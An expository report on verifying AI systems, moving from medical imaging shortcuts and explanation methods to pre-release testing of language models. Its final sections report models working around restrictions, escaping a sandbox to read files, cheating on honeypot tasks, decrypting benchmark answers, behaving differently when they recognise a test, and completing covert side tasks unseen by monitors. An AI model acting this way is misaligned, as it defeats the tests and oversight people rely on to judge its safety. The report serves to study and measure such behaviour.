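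One alternative is to act on every failure with the highest severity, whatever its product. *Use of failure mode and effects analysis for risk analysis*, which covers drug management in clinical trials, combines this rule with a ranking of the other failures. Another alternative is to replace the product with a more elaborate formula, as in *A fuzzy ZE-number group decision-making framework using BWM and MABAC*. Such a formula can represent experts' uncertainty but still depends on their judgements.

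When there are enough data, it seems better to follow aviation and compare the measured failure rate with a limit based on severity, because analysts then don't have to multiply ratings. For the hip detector, a hospital could set a maximum number of missed fractures a year and test whether the model stays below it. Rare groups would still be a problem, because a failure rate based on six cases is very unreliable.

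### Automatic discovery of failing groups

Auditors can easily read ten errors, but thousands require another method, such as a slice discovery program, which searches for groups of similar inputs on which a model does badly. Typically, a neural network turns each image into a list of numbers so that similar images have similar lists, and the program looks for clusters with many errors. Unlike SMIRK's testers, the auditors do not have to define the groups beforehand.

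*Domino* (2022), an early method, counted a group as useful only if the model performed worse on it and its members had something recognisable in common. The paper also proposed testing such programs on models with known weaknesses. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) describes the resulting public collection of 886 test problems. Some contain rare types of image, some misleading correlations and some wrong labels.

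*CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a common score for such tests:

Precision@10 = (1/t) Σᵢ maxⱼ P₁₀(Sᵢ, Dⱼ)

Here t is the number of known failing groups, Sᵢ is one of them and Dⱼ is a group the program found. P₁₀ is the share of the ten most typical images in Dⱼ that belong to Sᵢ. The score measures how many real weaknesses a program finds. For each known group, it uses only the best match and ignores everything else the program found, so a program that reports 100 groups can get a perfect score even if 95 are meaningless.

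Chance alone can produce many false findings. Suppose a model is wrong on 2.5% of images, at random, and a program examines 100 separate groups of 20 images. On average, at least one group will contain three or more errors, a rate of 15% or higher. The program will find more such groups if it uses the errors to form them. Auditors should therefore look for groups in one part of the data and measure their error rates in another.

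No general figure exists for how often the groups found are real. *HiBug2* (2025) points out that researchers have no standard way to evaluate these programs, and that error groups in ordinary data have no correct answers to check them against. It also found that several groups can reflect one underlying weakness. Fixing one group improved the model's accuracy on others that shared some of its features.

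A person usually still has to work out what the images in a group have in common, and may guess wrong. According to *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), most earlier studies with human participants did not check whether the model did worse on the groups people described. *GH-ESD* (2025) proposes a stricter test that keeps an explanation only if errors become more likely as images fit it better. For the hip detector, a radiologist could grade bones from normal to severely abnormal and see whether the error rate rises with each grade.

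Recent medical work is cautiously positive. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports meaningful groups in both synthetic and real medical images. The synthetic results are easier to check because the researchers planted the weaknesses themselves. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) looks for patients on whom prediction models disagree. It recommends that audits correct for the number of groups tested and report their chance of detecting a real difference. Its clearest result was for a broad group of heart patients, and results for smaller groups were less certain. The paper treats such findings as reasons to investigate, not as proof that a model is unsafe.

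### Later audits and what regulators ask for

Several evaluations from 2025 and 2026 repeat parts of the hip audit. AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch-led study shows AI's accuracy for fracture detection* reports a 2025 test of a commercial program, RBfracture, at three hospitals. The overall AUC was between 0.90 and 0.95, but at one hospital the program did significantly worse on wrists, hands and fingers. The researchers concluded that the program might need local testing. They left hips out because there were too few hip fractures.

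Small subgroups also limited the 2026 study *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. It covered 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers. On images from one manufacturer's machines, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower with AI, but that subgroup had 35 cancers, so the difference amounts to two cancers.

Hospitals can add to this evidence once a model is in use. *State of the AI* describes a hospital team that has monitored its own radiology programs under formal plans since 2024 and uses the results to improve its estimates of how often failures occur. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes reviewing AI failures case by case, without blame. Two clinicians classified five illustrative cases and agreed on every point, but real incidents may be harder to reconstruct.

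The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers seeking premarket approval to state what a device is for and which patients it suits. According to guidance that Liu and colleagues quote, the label should include any differences related to gender, race or ethnicity. Oakden-Rayner's thesis says the FDA allowed manufacturers to sell low- and medium-risk AI systems without randomised trials, provided they monitored the systems afterwards.

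Few manufacturers appear to have gone further. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports an analysis of AI devices cleared up to 5 December 2025. Researchers could link only 34 of them (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, and only three devices had been tested for effects on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Manufacturers may have given the FDA evidence they did not publish.

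NICE, which advises the health service in Britain but does not license devices, has consulted on using AI to detect fractures in urgent care. Clinical experts told its committee that the software would assist healthcare professionals rather than replace them. If so, an audit would also have to test whether those professionals notice the software's mistakes.

*Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, recommends setting a minimum performance for each patient group in advance and not using a model for any group where it performs below that minimum. Only one of the studies it reviewed reported results by group in the recommended way, and none had set a minimum.

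## Chest X-ray classifiers: what explanation methods reveal and miss

The radiologist who audited the hip detector found its weakness by reading its mistakes. This does not work when a model gets the right answers for the wrong reason, because the test set then contains few mistakes. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups published classifiers that seemed to recognise the disease in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; final version 2021) found in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that classifiers of this kind owed most of their performance to features unrelated to disease, such as the letters that mark a patient's left or right side.

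### High scores on familiar sources, low scores elsewhere

Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. It correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no reliable connection to the disease. To study shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues trained their own classifiers the same way as the published ones, using two collections of X-rays.

| Collection | Without COVID-19 | With COVID-19 |
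|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 112,120 images from one US hospital | 408 images from scientific publications and websites |
| Valencia | 96,270 images from one Spanish hospital | 1,596 images from several hospitals in the same region |

The mixed collection resembles the data behind the published classifiers. The Valencia collection was supposed to be fairer because all its images came from one region and one research team published them.

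The team tested each classifier on held-out images from its own collection and then on the other collection. The AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the classifiers lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing, respectively.

DeGrave and colleagues looked for other explanations for the drop. Simpler models showed the same drop, and it remained when the team counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The team concluded that shortcuts were the best explanation. Differences in image quality could still account for part of the drop, since they can also mislead a classifier that doesn't rely on shortcuts.

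### Why the held-out images could not reveal the problem

The high scores came from how the collections were put together. Near-duplicates were not the cause, because the team kept all images of a patient in the same data set. In the mixed collection, images with COVID-19 came from one source and images without it from another. A classifier that recognised the source of 99% of the images would also get 99% of the diagnoses right, without using the lungs. The held-out images came from the same two sources, so the shortcut worked just as well on them. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers, calls this "worst-case confounding" in an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

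A larger test set would not have helped. With 18,400 held-out images, Hoeffding's inequality would put the measured accuracy within one percentage point of the true accuracy, but only for patients whose diagnosis determines where their X-ray comes from, and no hospital has such patients. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that validation and test sets often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data.

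The Valencia collection had a milder form of the problem. The X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back in 58% of its COVID-19-positive images and 5% of its negative ones. A rule that reported COVID-19 for every front-to-back image would have an AUC of about (0.58 + 0.95) / 2, or 0.77.

Testing at another hospital can also miss shortcuts that work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If COVID-19 were more common among men at both hospitals, a classifier could use sex as a clue and keep part of its score at the second. For this reason, the team attributes only a minority of the classifiers' performance to real signs of disease. They inferred this from the drop in AUC and the shortcuts they found, and did not measure it directly.

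### What the main explanation methods compute

Many explanation methods produce heatmaps, also called attribution or saliency maps. The simplest uses the gradient:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here S is the model's score for a class and x is the image. The gradient measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score. This can differ greatly from the effect of removing part of the image. If a marker has already pushed the score close to its maximum, making the marker slightly brighter barely changes the score, so the gradient there is close to zero even if removing the marker would lower the score a lot.

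Integrated gradients, a refinement, adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral image, such as a black one, to the real image. DeGrave and colleagues used a version called expected gradients, which averages over many starting images:

φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ]

φᵢ is the importance of pixel i, f the model's output, x′ a random training image without COVID-19, and α a random number between 0 and 1.

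Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which consists of many small grids called feature maps. Each feature map Aᵏ records where in the image the network found a certain pattern. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight and adds them up:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Z is the number of cells in a grid. Suppose one feature map responds to white letters and has a weight of 2, while another responds to cloudy lung tissue and has a weight of 0.5. A cell with a value of 3 for letters contributes 6 to the heatmap, and a cell with a value of 4 for cloudy tissue contributes 2, so the letters appear brighter. The heatmap is coarse. If a 7 by 7 grid covers an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a marker may share a cell with the patient's shoulder.

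In occlusion testing, testers cover one part of the image at a time and run the model again. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence as log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of disease. It starts at −3, adds 1 for each cloudy lung and adds 4 for a certain marker. An image with two cloudy lungs and the marker has log-odds of 3, or a probability of 95%.

| Part covered | Log-odds | Probability | Drop in percentage points |
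|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 95.3% | – |
| Left lung | 2 | 88.1% | 7.2 |
| Right lung | 2 | 88.1% | 7.2 |
| Heart | 3 | 95.3% | 0 |
| Marker | −1 | 26.9% | 68.4 |

The test correctly identifies the marker as the main influence. But suppose the image also contains an arrow, and the classifier adds 4 if it finds either the marker or the arrow. Covering one of them changes nothing, because the other is still there. The heatmap would highlight only the lungs, although the classifier depends mostly on the annotations. Testers could cover two patches at once, but an image with 49 patches has 1,176 pairs to test.

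Engineers can also generate an image that produces a strong response. Cima and colleagues describe this as

x₀ = argmax (g(x) − R(x))

where g is any value inside the network, such as the score for COVID-19, and R is a penalty for unnatural images. A program usually starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step. If the result contained a hospital's logo and no lungs, engineers would have a strong reason to look for a shortcut. But the program can produce many different images, and Cima and colleagues warn that papers usually show the ones that are easiest to interpret.

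Concept-based tests measure how sensitive a classifier is to a feature that people can name. In the best-known one, TCAV, testers collect images with the feature, such as a hospital tag, and images without it. They find the direction in the network's internal values that separates the two groups. Then they check whether a small step in that direction would raise the class score for each image of a class. If the score would rise for 95 of 100 images, the TCAV score is 0.95. Testers compare this with the scores for random groups of images to rule out chance.

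### Markers, shoulders and generated X-rays

The heatmaps for the COVID-19 classifiers sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also frequently highlighted side markers, as well as arrows that appeared only in the images from publications. Other highlighted areas included the edges of the image and the diaphragm, which radiologists do not routinely use to look for COVID-19.

Expected gradients can exaggerate the importance of markers because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the starting image, and white letters on a dark background differ greatly from the same area in most other X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues therefore needed further evidence.

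The researchers trained two image generators, one to make COVID-negative X-rays look COVID-positive and one to do the reverse. To discourage needless changes, a penalty encouraged the pair to reproduce the original image after it went through both. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also often added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. Because the generators learned from the X-rays alone, these changes showed how the sources differed, not what the classifiers used. The researchers then gave the altered images to the classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the new class.

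The most direct evidence came from editing the X-rays by hand. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. In a separate test, they moved the shoulders in an image without COVID-19 to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in images with the disease. They reported the classifier's outputs as log-odds, converted here to probabilities.

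| Change | Log-odds | Probability of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Image without COVID-19 receives the other marker | −13.86 → −0.01 | About 1 in a million → 50% |
| Image with COVID-19 receives the other marker | 10.00 → 4.37 | 99.995% → 98.8% |
| Shoulders moved in an image without COVID-19 | −11.24 → −4.77 | About 1 in 76,000 → 0.8% |

As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches the same size as the marker. In the image with COVID-19, none lowered the log-odds as much as swapping the marker did. In the image without COVID-19, only four raised the log-odds more than the marker did, judging by the reported significance level.

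The choice of scale also matters. In the second row, the log-odds fell by more than half, but the probability fell by only 1.2 percentage points, so a heatmap based on probabilities would barely have shown the marker.

These edits show that the marker affected the output for two X-rays. To measure its average effect, testers would have to repeat the swap on many images. Janizek similarly says in the Allen School account that a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that problems become clear only over many.

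### Testing heatmaps with random weights

A heatmap can look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a properly trained network. A useful method should give clearly different heatmaps in both tests.

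Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test of replacing the network's weights with random ones. Guided backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. The heatmaps from these two methods hardly changed when the weights became random, so they cannot show what a network has learned.

After the team randomised several blocks of layers, many of the integrated gradients values changed sign, but the outline of a bird in the original photograph remained visible. Integrated gradients multiplies the gradient by the picture, so even random gradients can leave the picture recognisable. A simple edge detector, which involves no trained model, also produced images very similar to some heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues warn that confirmation bias may lead people who see the outline of the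 right object to take it as proof that the network used the object.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, finding that the results of the random-weight test depend on the task. It used images with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained different networks to classify one or the other. On these tasks, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. The paper still accepts that explanation methods need checking, so the practical lesson is to run the check on one's own model and images. Passing shows only that the heatmap depends on the model, not that it marks every important feature.

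### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues suspected from the start that the data sources would cause trouble. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied testers with no such suspicion. To do so, they planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays in the pre-puberty group, one of five bone-age categories, so that a network trained to estimate bone age would learn to use the tag. The other shortcuts were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

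To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they measured

SC = P(f(x + c) = j | f(x) ≠ j)

This is the share of images from outside class j that switch to j when the testers add the shortcut c. They called a network flawed if the share was above 85% and normal if it was below 10% for every shortcut. They then compared heatmaps using a similarity score, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays with the tag. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of an image.

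| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network on images with the tag, and an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on images with the tag, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Flawed and normal networks, on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

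The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the flawed network used it, but they also highlighted it, only somewhat less clearly, when the normal network did not use it. A tester who sees the tag highlighted in a heatmap therefore cannot conclude that the network depends on it.

The last row covers testers who look only at images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these testers would not notice the problem from the heatmaps. For three of the methods, the scores are low enough to suggest that the two networks' heatmaps differed. But a tester usually has no normal network to compare against, and nothing in the heatmap would point to a tag that isn't in the image.

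TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them by name, with few false alarms. It did not detect the blur even when the team tested for it by name. When the team tested only for other concepts, the results for flawed and normal networks were too similar to tell apart.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The team warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

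| Network and participants | SmoothGrad | TCAV | Most influential training images | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, no warning | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Flawed, no warning | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Normal, warning | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Flawed, warning | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the flawed network, though SmoothGrad and TCAV made people more cautious, lowering the median rating from 4 to the neutral 3. With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected it. Radiologists might do better on X-rays than these participants did on dog images, but they would still have to know which features to question.

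*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common way to compare explanation methods on unknown shortcuts and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective. This claim is compatible with the low scores in the heatmap table because explanations can contain traces of a shortcut that a person looking at one network would not recognise.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Heatmaps cannot mark some shortcuts because they have no specific location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers tuned to particular cues and found that image sharpness and contrast differed between X-rays with and without COVID-19 in COVIDx, a widely used collection. Three collections assembled by medical professionals did not have these shortcuts. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025)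 adds that heatmaps can miss a model's sensitivity to geometric changes.

Other cues are invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites evidence that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it. In earlier work, the same researchers compared heatmaps for Alzheimer's disease with heatmaps for sex and race, and found that the disease classifiers used demographic shortcuts. Testers can make such comparisons without seeing the cue, but they still need to choose which patient characteristics to include.

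Heatmaps are also hard to test well. Testers often remove the pixels that a heatmap marks as important and check whether the model's output changes. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, the result depends on how many pixels they remove at a time, what they replace them with and which class score they measure.

Newer methods are meant to depend less on a person suspecting a problem first. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a method that looks for images with unusual explanations or internal values, turns the suspected feature into a concept like those in TCAV, and uses that concept to find more affected images. The paper applies the method to four medical tasks.

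*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a method for finding shortcuts in a classifier for collapsed lungs. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a classifier may learn to detect the drain. The method extracts 12,288 features from an X-ray network, keeps the 120 that best separate images with and without the disease, and uses a language model to rate how likely each is to be a shortcut. One version of the prompt mentions tubes and drains. Another describes shortcuts only as cues that are not themselves evidence of the disease, which is closer to the situation of a tester who has no particular shortcut in mind. The method depends on the language model recognising a feature and identifying it as medically irrelevant, so it may miss cues that are invisible or spread across the whole image.

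### The role of explanations in aviation verification

EASA's objectives EXP-02 and EXP-03 assume that explanations can help rule out unintended behaviour. Cima and colleagues describe how engineers might apply explanation methods to the trained model to check that the data match the operating conditions, as the statistical guarantees assume. The engineers start from the hypothesis that the model uses the data in a way that does not match the operating conditions, and look for enough evidence to reject it. Cima and colleagues place this work either in the independent check of data and learning, near the end of the process, or earlier.

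The comparison with a statistical test is useful but incomplete. Clean heatmaps are good evidence against a shortcut only if they would probably have revealed one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model uses a shortcut, and a general review of heatmaps would find it 30% of the time. After a review that finds nothing, the chance is still

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%

If engineers instead suspect a particular cue and use a test that would detect it 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance that the model relies on that cue from 20% to about 1%. The experiments on unknown shortcuts suggest that a 95% detection rate is realistic only for visible cues that someone has thought of.

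Cima and colleagues warn about confirmation bias and want requirements for heatmaps to be set before engineers choose a method. They say heatmaps should change when the weights or labels are randomized, and the method should not use the correct answers. They also suggest that heatmaps should be brightest around the objects to detect. That last requirement is risky because if a model relies on the background, a faithful heatmap will be brightest there, and engineers might wrongly reject the method instead of the model.

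They also point out that many methods explain detections, but a missed aircraft may be the more dangerous error for a traffic system. Explaining why a network found nothing is harder, because the output contains no object for engineers to start from.

### Explanations for developers, pilots and doctors

Vidot and colleagues list four groups who may need explanations of an aviation system: designers, authorities, pilots and accident investigators. A developer has weeks to compare thousands of heatmaps, edit images and retrain the model, while a pilot has seconds to decide whether to trust one output.

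For the traffic detector, Cima and colleagues suggest showing the pilot an enlarged picture of the detected object. The pilot can then see at once whether it is an aircraft, though the picture doesn't show how the network works. They also suggest using different colours for positions the network has detected and positions the tracker has extrapolated.

A doctor could use an outline around a suspected fracture in the same way. A heatmap over the lungs is less helpful because it shows where the classifier found evidence, but not whether that evidence is a sign of disease. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia may read the heatmap as confirmation. Doctors also can't be expected to discover a shortcut from single cases, since even developers need many images to do that.

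MathWorks, which sells software for this kind of verification, illustrates it with a pneumonia classifier. In *Verification and Validation for AI*, product manager García presents a Grad-CAM heatmap as a way to increase trust in the model but does not test whether the heatmap shows what the model relied on. The demonstration also proves that very small pixel changes cannot alter the answer for 402 of 624 test images. A classifier that relied on hospital markers could pass the same test, because replacing a marker changes a few pixels by a large amount. The example shows how to run the tools and is not evidence that the model is ready for patients.

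### What to put in the verification file

An explanation is most useful in a verification file when it leads to an experiment. If heatmaps suggest that a classifier uses side markers, engineers can paste a marker into images it classifies as negative and count how many become positive, with random patches pasted into the same images as a control. If the marker changes the class of none of 300 independent images, the 3/n rule puts the rate for this marker below about 1%, and the team can compare that with a limit set in advance.

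If the answers change, the safety assessment can include the result as a failure case with an estimated rate. Suppose 5% of healthy patients at a hospital have the misleading marker on their X-rays, and it turns 40% of their correct results into false alarms. The marker then causes false alarms in 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%, of healthy patients. The finding also casts doubt on the original test score, because the test set may have contained too few patients with misleading markers. Retraining the classifier without markers would again require new test data.

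No explanation method can provide such a rate for a shortcut that nobody has identified, and plausible heatmaps should not replace missing test data. To break the link between source and diagnosis, developers need images of sick and healthy patients from the same hospitals and machines, processed in the same way. DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting data that match the patients the system will serve. They also suggest training classifiers to grade the visible signs of disease in the lungs, instead of predicting only whether a patient has COVID-19.

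## General-purpose language models: tests before release

A general-purpose language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, answers questions on almost any subject and writes software. It can also work as an agent, carrying out long tasks on a computer by itself. Before release, developers test the trained model, collect its failures and use them to judge how risky it is. This work serves the same function as learning process verification, although developers don't call it that or follow the aviation process. It is harder than in the earlier cases because nobody can list all the conditions the model will meet, and the model may recognise a test and behave differently.

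### From finished training to release

A system card is a developer's public report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers one model offered in two forms with the same weights. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors, which are divided in the same way, on 9 November.

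Testers use several versions of the model:

| Version | Safeguards | What testers can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful-only" version | None | What a malicious user could obtain if every safeguard failed |
| Mythos 5.1 | Looser in biology and cybersecurity | The model's own abilities and behaviour |
| Fable 5.1 | Full set | What ordinary users will experience |

Most results come from copies of the models saved at the end of training. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, but a refusal rate measured on Fable does not apply to Mythos, because Fable's safeguards may have blocked requests that the model would have answered.

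Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Outside evaluators also tested versions with and without safety training, and their findings contributed to the risk judgements and the decision to launch. One of them was METR, which studies how capable and dangerous AI systems are.

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic tests its models against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishes the findings. It reports the tests in a system card and sets out its argument about the risk of catastrophic harm in a separate risk report, which is the nearest equivalent to a safety case. Each new system card updates the claims in the latest risk report.

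OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Next, staff use the model while OpenAI tests its alignment, meaning whether it acts as intended, and monitors its behaviour. Finally, OpenAI releases the model with protections against large-scale misuse. The model must pass a review before moving from one stage to the next.

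Under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August. Under these policies, the company that built the model judges the evidence, whereas aircraft manufacturers have to convince a regulator.

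### How testers found the failures

Anthropic combined several methods for Mythos 5.1, and they found different problems.

| Method | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Single harmful or harmless requests | More undesirable answers to harmful requests than recent Claude models; few refusals of harmless ones |
| Longer conversations | About as safe as Mythos 5 |
| Automated audit | Slightly more misaligned behaviour than Claude Opus 5, less than Mythos 5 |
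| Monitoring of use inside Anthropic | Rare cases of working around restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs |
| Outside testing | One case of using a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, rated low severity |

In an automated audit, other AI models set up scenarios, interact with the model under test and grade the transcripts. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes an audit of 2,300 sessions covering about 1,150 scenarios, some with real computer tools in a sandbox. In separate computer tasks where the models were told not to take illegitimate shortcuts, Mythos Preview took them in 3.8% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 31.6%.

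An audit of this size can easily miss rare problems. A failure that occurs in one session in 10,000 has only a 21% chance of appearing in 2,300 independent sessions. Auditors therefore try to provoke failures, so the failure rate in the audit does not estimate the rate in use. Monitoring covers far more outputs and more natural situations, but the monitor can miss failures. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at completing covert side tasks undetected, and treated this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The monitoring found no long-term strategic deception, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well the monitor can detect such deception.

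Some tests had no clear pass mark. On a simulated influence campaign, the helpful-only version scored within the range for one of Anthropic's risk thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to show differences between strong models and because its targets were simulated people.

One test of Mythos 5.2 examined whether the model could replace rare expertise in developing biological or chemical weapons. Expert teams used it to work on two research scenarios. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model falls short of the threshold but asks what result would have crossed it. EASA's objective LM-02 avoids this problem by requiring acceptance levels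 to be set before training begins.

### No operating conditions to sample from

Daedalean could list the light, visibility and distance conditions for which it designed its runway detector, but no such list is possible for Claude. A user may ask about a medicine, paste in a contract or give the model access to a company's servers for a day. An agent's actions also change the inputs it receives next, as with the simulated delivery vehicle, so even a full list of opening requests would not describe the situations that follow.

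The failure rate in service is

R = Σ wₛrₛ

where s is a kind of situation, wₛ its share of all use and rₛ the failure rate in it. Testers can measure rₛ for the situations they think of, but they don't know the shares and can't include situations nobody has thought of. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 5% of one kind of conversation. If that kind makes up one conversation in a million, it causes one failure in 20 million conversations. If it makes up one in a thousand, it causes one in 20,000. The test result is the same in both cases.

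Past conversations can help estimate the share of each kind of request. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests drawn from real use and from people trying to provoke harmful answers. Astra was safer on these and refused fewer harmless requests. The comparison is useful because OpenAI tested both models on the same kind of material, but it chose the requests for their difficulty, so they do not represent ordinary use. Records from an older model also can't show what people will attempt with a more capable one.

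Developers partly avoid the need for a failure rate by using capability thresholds. If a model cannot do the work of a rare weapons expert, its risk in that area is limited however often people ask it for help. This argument weakens as models improve. Once a model exceeds a threshold, the safety case depends on its safeguards, and testers again have to find out how often those safeguards fail and in which situations.

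### When the model recognises the test

A language model can infer from the details of a task that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. An aircraft detector, by contrast, processes an image the same way in a test as in flight. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports an extreme case of evaluation awareness. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A correct answer obtained this way is not evidence of the search skill the test was meant to measure.

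The simplest way to measure awareness is to count how often a model mentions being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the same outside summary as the audit figures, reports about 30% more such comments from Mythos Preview than from Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the rise mainly to more refusals and to the way the model phrased them, so the count can rise without much change in the model's reasoning. The count also misses awareness that the model doesn't express.

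Testers can tell a model that it is being tested and measure how its behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this by adding one line to a honeypot, a task that contains a deliberate opportunity to cheat. The line said that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring the behaviour of agents.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
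|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The change was 27 percentage points for Fable 5.2 and only 4 for its predecessor. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The line also contains a hint about what is being measured, so the model may have treated it as an instruction to behave well.

Work at OpenAI suggests that this distinction is important. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. They compared success rates in safety tests with those for comparable decisions in real use:

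gap = success rate in tests − success rate in use

The gap was negative for all six models, meaning they behaved less safely in tests than in use. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test changed its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose changed the rate substantially in the opposite direction. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose. For example, an agent might treat a warning as an obstacle meant to test its persistence and ignore it.

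Awareness can therefore make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. Suppose a model fails in 10% of cases when it takes a situation as real and in 2% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 43% of the tests, the measured failure rate will be

0.57 × 10% + 0.43 × 2% ≈ 6.6%

and the true rate in use will be about half as high again. If recognising a test raised the failure rate to 20% instead, the measured rate would be 14.3%, which is too high. Testers can't correct the result without knowing the effect on behaviour as well as the share of tests recognised. As with the COVID-19 classifiers, a larger sample would not help.

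### What the model's internal activity can add

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. A language model represents each piece of text as long lists of numbers, which change from layer to layer. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to an idea, much as TCAV does for image classifiers. A pattern for "this is a test" can be active even when the model's output doesn't mention a test.

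Anthropic uses such readings in its audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

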